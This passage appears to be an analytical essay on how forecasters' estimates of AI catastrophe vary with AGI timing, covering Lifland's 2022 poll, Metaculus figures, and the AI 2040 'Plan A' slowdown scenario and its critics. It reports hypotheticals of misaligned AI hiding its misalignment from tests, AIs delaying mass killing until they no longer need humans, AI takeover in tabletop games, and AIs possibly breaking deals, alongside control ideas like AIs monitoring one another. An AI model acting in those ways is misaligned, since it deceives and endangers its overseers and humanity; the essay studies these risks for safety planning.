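The difficulty of alignment affects the slope of the risk curve as well as its level. If alignment is as manageable as Pope thinks, the risk is already low, so more time can't reduce it much. If researchers are as far from a solution as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, ten more years might not change much either. The steepest curves make most sense for people who think alignment is hard but could be solved with a few decades of work.

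Belrose argued in an essay that training would almost certainly remove a secret plan to harm people, because developers can inspect and change every connection in an AI's network, which nobody can do with a brain. A commenter objected that current tools can't distinguish an AI that behaves well everywhere from one that behaves well only in conditions like its training. Belrose agreed that everything depends on whether good behaviour carries over to new situations, and took language models as strong evidence that it does.

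Lifland took a middle view of how useful alignment research is before strong AI exists. Until GPT-3 came out in 2020, researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study, and Belrose thinks the theories they produced did little good and possibly some harm. McAleese's straight line, by contrast, holds only if research in the early years helps about as much as research in the late ones.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, used the same two inputs as McAleese's earlier model, a starting risk and a rate of safety progress. He weighed them against the deaths of people alive today, about 170,000 a day, whom superintelligence might save. The best delay was usually less than ten years. For many settings, he recommended moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment, though he warned that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. Bostrom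 left future generations out of the calculation. Including them would favour longer delays, because the loss from a catastrophe would be far greater with no change in the loss from deaths during the delay.

Finally, people may be imagining different causes of delay. AGI might be hard to build. A war might delay it and also wreck the cooperation needed for safety, a danger McAleese raised. Governments might ban it after an accident, or agree to slow down, as the US and China do in the AI 2040 proposal. Any of these could put AGI in the same window of Lifland's poll, so respondents had to average over them to choose a single percentage.

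## How the question has been answered since

Within a month, Lifland's question had moved to Metaculus, the forecasting site. Kokotajlo left a link to the new version under the elifland post on 10 October 2022. Its windows are nearly the same, except that the last one stops at the end of 2099. In November 2025, Metaculus showed these figures:

| AGI arrives | Thread median | Metaculus figure |
|---|---|---|
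| Before 2025 | 87% | 50% |
| 2025–2030 | 74.5% | 50% |
| 2030–2040 | 65% | 28% |
| 2040–2060 | 46% | 16% |
| After 2060 | 34% | 15% |

The right-hand column may not be a crowd's forecast, because Metaculus shows the figures under the heading "My Prediction" with no count of forecasters. The last three look like numbers somebody chose, but the two 50s could be a default that nobody changed.

If these are real forecasts, the risk is lower than in the thread for every window, and it falls by 70% from 2025–2030 to the last window, compared with 54% in the thread. Stopping at 2099 doesn't explain the low final figure, because leaving out the latest arrivals should raise it if later arrivals are safer.

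A narrower question on the same site has a far lower forecast. *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024) drew 142 forecasters, who put the chance at 2% as of October 2025.

The answers differ partly because they concern different outcomes. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Lifland told the AXRP podcast that he thinks it less than 50% likely that a misaligned AI would kill everyone. If an AI had taken over, keeping people alive would take very few of its resources, so even a slight concern for them might be enough for it to do so. In the thread, people surviving with no say over their future would count as a catastrophe but not as extinction.

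The five-year deadline could matter too. In the AI 2027 scenario, superintelligence exists by December 2027, but the AIs wait until 2030 to kill people, to be sure they can manage without humans. Metaculus forecasters expected 28.7 months between a weak form of AGI and the first superintelligence, which would take up nearly half of the five years.

But another Metaculus question has no such deadline. It asks whether AI will cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100, and 76 forecasters also gave that 2%. So the deadline probably isn't what keeps the number low. To get from 28% to 2% by the choice of outcome alone, only about one AI catastrophe in fourteen could leave so few survivors, which is much more hopeful than Lifland's "less than 50%". It is more likely that different people answered the different questions, or took them less seriously. (Nobody can collect points for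 correctly predicting human extinction.)

### Lifland's timeline got shorter

Lifland and Kokotajlo published the history of their median dates for AGI in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), and revised those dates that April in the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They now use "AGI", which the thread left undefined, to mean an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

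| When they made the forecast | Lifland's median | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the thread | 2050 | 2029 |
| January 2024 | 2038 | 2027 |
| April 2025 | 2031 | 2028 |
| November 2025 | 2035 | 2030 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2033 | about mid-2029 |

Most of the change in Lifland's forecast came early. He no longer remembers exactly why he had reached 2038 by January 2024, but thinks it was probably because AI progress, including GPT-4, was faster than he had expected. Later that year, early versions of his forecasting model gave shorter timelines than he expected, and AIs did better than he would have guessed on RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks. Corrections to the model and then a new version of it moved his date later, to 2035. Rapid progress in coding agents brought it forward again in early 2026, and in August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in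 *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had become slightly shorter still.

By his 2022 estimates, this should have made Lifland slightly more pessimistic, since he put the risk at 50% if AGI arrived in 2050 and 55% if it arrived in 2033. But lists of well-known people's estimates give his overall risk as 35% or 35–40%.

The shorter timeline can't explain the 35% total. The lowest point on Lifland's 2022 curve was 45%, so the total would be at least 45% however he spread his probability over the five windows. To reach 35%, he would have had to change the curve itself.

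Lifland may not have changed his estimate. By March 2023, one of the lists gave it as 35%, and the simplest explanation is that the lists repeat the narrower estimate from his review of MacAskill's book, which he wrote shortly before the thread. They are therefore poor evidence that he has become more hopeful.

The August update also changed what the dates mean. The three forecasters had never settled whether their medians allowed for governments slowing AI down, and some of them had been assuming no slowdown. They decided that from then on, every date would assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. In these forecasts, AGI therefore arrives late only if it is hard to build. This removes the ambiguity Kokotajlo had pointed out in 2022, but anyone using the new dates in the weighted sum for overall risk would first need to add the chance of a slowdown and the risk if there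 is one.

A commenter on the update noticed that Lifland's and Kokotajlo's forecast dates had not moved closer together, although Kokotajlo's median was by then less than two and a half years away. Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning. Their April medians fall in different time windows of the 2022 poll, and the typical respondent's risk estimates for those windows differed by nearly ten percentage points.

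### Ten years on purpose

On 9 July 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Greenblatt and three co-authors published *AI 2040: Plan A* through the AI Futures Project. It is a scenario like AI 2027, but it describes what they think should happen. In it, the US and China agree to prevent AI from rapidly automating its own improvement, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

All three had answered the thread. Lifland's curve was shallow and gave him only a modest reason to want a delay, yet he later put his name to Plan A, which calls for a ten-year one. These positions are consistent because his curve averaged over every way AGI might come late, most of which don't include a treaty, while Plan A is close to the coordinated slowdown he had counted among his three ways of succeeding.

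In 80,000 Hours' late July interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo said he thinks people are more likely than not to lose control of AI under current race conditions. With Plan A in force, he puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15%, which he compared to playing Russian roulette with everyone.

The 2022 answer that matches the 15% is the 75% he gave for an AGI in 2030–2040, not the 50% he gave for 2040–2060. In the plan, AI reaches the level of top human experts in the mid-2030s, which is already AGI by the definition he and Lifland now use. The two governments then hold it at that level until researchers know how to go further safely. Much of the delay therefore comes after AGI, and Lifland's poll could not measure it.

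Researchers use the time for alignment research, which proceeds in stages. They begin with ways of containing AIs they don't trust, such as having separately trained AIs monitor one another while teams of people try to break the defences. They then use better training data, redesigned training and tools for inspecting an AI's internal workings to produce expert-level AIs that are honest and cooperative. Vast numbers of those AIs do the remaining research, aiming to build systems that people can understand thoroughly or even prove safe. If this takes longer than planned, the pause continues.

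Kokotajlo thinks a few months would be nowhere near enough. A clever misaligned AI might hide its misalignment until it no longer had to, so developers can't rely on testing to find faults they can then fix. They may also have to stop and redo training several times on the way to superintelligence, and safer designs may be slower or need more computing power. He suspects that even a decade would be too short with only human researchers, though a few years might be enough with a billion aligned AIs thinking a hundred times faster than people.

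Plan A also addresses Kokotajlo's old worry about a hardware overhang. He now estimates that if the deal collapsed, developers could have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as before. Plan A therefore calls for governments to be able to destroy any data centre built after the deal. It suggests that the US build in Mongolia and China build in Canada, so that each could disable its rival's machines without attacking its rival's territory. AI companies would also have to publish nearly everything about their research, so that outsiders could check it and other companies could catch up.

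The pace would not feel slow, since the authors expect the economy to double roughly every year when growth peaks, and only 8% of Americans to still be in paid work by 2036 or 2037.

Kokotajlo's team has tested the idea in tabletop exercises, in which people play governments, companies and the AIs themselves. About ten of their roughly one hundred games began with the US and China already interested in a deal like Plan A, and those went much better on average. The failures are more informative about delay. In about two games, the players restricted computing power without making research transparent. Few people could work with the AIs, and the AIs weren't doing alignment research, so several years passed with little progress. Then a new US administration removed the limits, AI quickly advanced to superintelligence, and misaligned AIs took over.

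Ten games are weak evidence, and the person playing the AIs may decide whether the AIs are aligned. Still, the games illustrate how a delay can be wasted, since the extra years lowered the risk only when the players used them for research.

The authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. If, for illustration, the risk were 60% without the plan and 15% with it, a 5% chance of the plan would lower the overall risk to about 58%, and a 20% chance would lower it to 51%. Someone can therefore think a managed delay would remove three quarters of the risk and still be almost as worried. Kokotajlo himself concludes that people will not solve these problems in time.

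### Objections to the plan

Several critics think the plan restrains the wrong thing. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement expects researchers to discover a method so efficient that modest hardware could run a superhuman AI. If companies had to publish their research, everyone would then have that method. The commenter wants governments to restrict the spread of AI knowledge, and sees a 98% chance of extinction or the loss of any real human control if the major labs carry on much as they have. In the discussion under *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, someone replied to a similar worry that such big jumps have been rare at computing levels far below the frontier, and that it is unclear why the plan would make them more common. Kokotajlo said he was open to tighter restrictions if the political will appeared, but thought limits on what researchers may say would make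 it harder for the public to judge the risks.

Another commenter would have governments control hardware rather than training methods, and doubts that regulators could slow the invention of new methods by more than a factor of two. In the commenter's mock scenario, an Indian company finds a training method that makes its AI subtly smarter. India's lenient regulator approves it and other companies copy it. An overstretched American agency, which is also handling complaints about an ocean computing cluster that harms fish, takes months to persuade the president to object. The commenter argues that governments could instead dismantle chip factories, and that if their agreement to do so later failed, rebuilding the supply chain and training advanced AI again would take ten to twenty years.

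Kokotajlo called this plausibly as good as Plan A or better. His main worry is a secret project, because a hidden stock of 100,000 chips could be decisive in a world that had scrapped its data centres, though it would matter little in a world full of them. A staff member at Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, who worked on the scenario also prefers tight limits on computing power, which might gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

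The disagreement is about whether a long wait makes the world safer. The commenter who wants to dismantle the factories expects an AGI built in a hundred years to go better than one built now, because countries may become more democratic and peaceful. If the great powers of 2126 got on as well as France and Germany do today, restarting AI development would be much less frightening. The plan depends less on an agreement lasting. One of its authors puts the chance that a slowdown deal would collapse or become badly impaired within five years at 35–40%. That risk is a reason to do as much alignment research as possible while the deal holds, and to let AI become good enough to help.

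That help may be less reliable than the authors hope. The LessWrong review *Plan A by AI 2040* discusses a step planned for 2035, in which people make deals with misaligned AIs as a third line of defence. The reviewer thinks such deals are worth trying, but questions whether those AIs would keep their word, or stay the same for long enough to be bound by a promise.

Kokotajlo worries most that regulators will approve a dangerous AI by mistake, probably early on, before they and the scientists have had time to learn. His second worry is that the deal will break down, perhaps because of a war over Taiwan unrelated to AI. He thinks the world would then be no worse off than if there had been no deal, since alignment research would have advanced and the new data centres would be gone. Someone who doubts that governments would destroy the data centres has less reason to agree.

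### Risk and dates, asked separately

Fifty-nine leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety answered a survey in February 2026 in connection with the Summit on Existential Security. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. The mean was 34%, and individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%. Their median answer to a separate question about the date of AGI was 2033.

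The survey's 25% is lower than the thread's median for any window, although the survey's wording covers extinction from any cause. The two groups may have few members in common, so the difference doesn't show that people in the field have become less worried since 2022. Some respondents pointed out that permanent disempowerment need not be an existential catastrophe if human values survive. Nobody asked the respondents how the risk would change if AGI arrived at a different time, so the two medians can't show whether they would welcome a delay.

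Lifland wanted the risk curve partly to help choose between interventions. Forethought addresses that choice in its essay on whether short timelines offer more leverage, meaning that the same effort does more good if AGI arrives soon.

A project's leverage, or how much it reduces risk, can be greater in a scenario where the risk is lower. Suppose a research project would cut the risk from 75% to 74% if AGI arrives before 2030, and from 46% to 43% if it arrives in the 2040s. The reduction is one percentage point in the earlier scenario and three in the later one. But if the earlier scenario is four times as likely, it contributes more to the project's expected benefit. A risk curve shows only the 75% and the 46%. To choose a project, a funder also needs the size of each reduction and the chance of each date.

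Both are hard to estimate for later dates because the work will have to succeed in a changed world. If AI takes over AI research only by the end of 2035, Forethought expects that AI at least as capable as today's will have had a decade to spread through the economy and society. There may also have been a brief AI winter after developers reached the limits of current methods. Research on today's systems might have had ten years to produce results, or it might be about a kind of AI that nobody builds any more.
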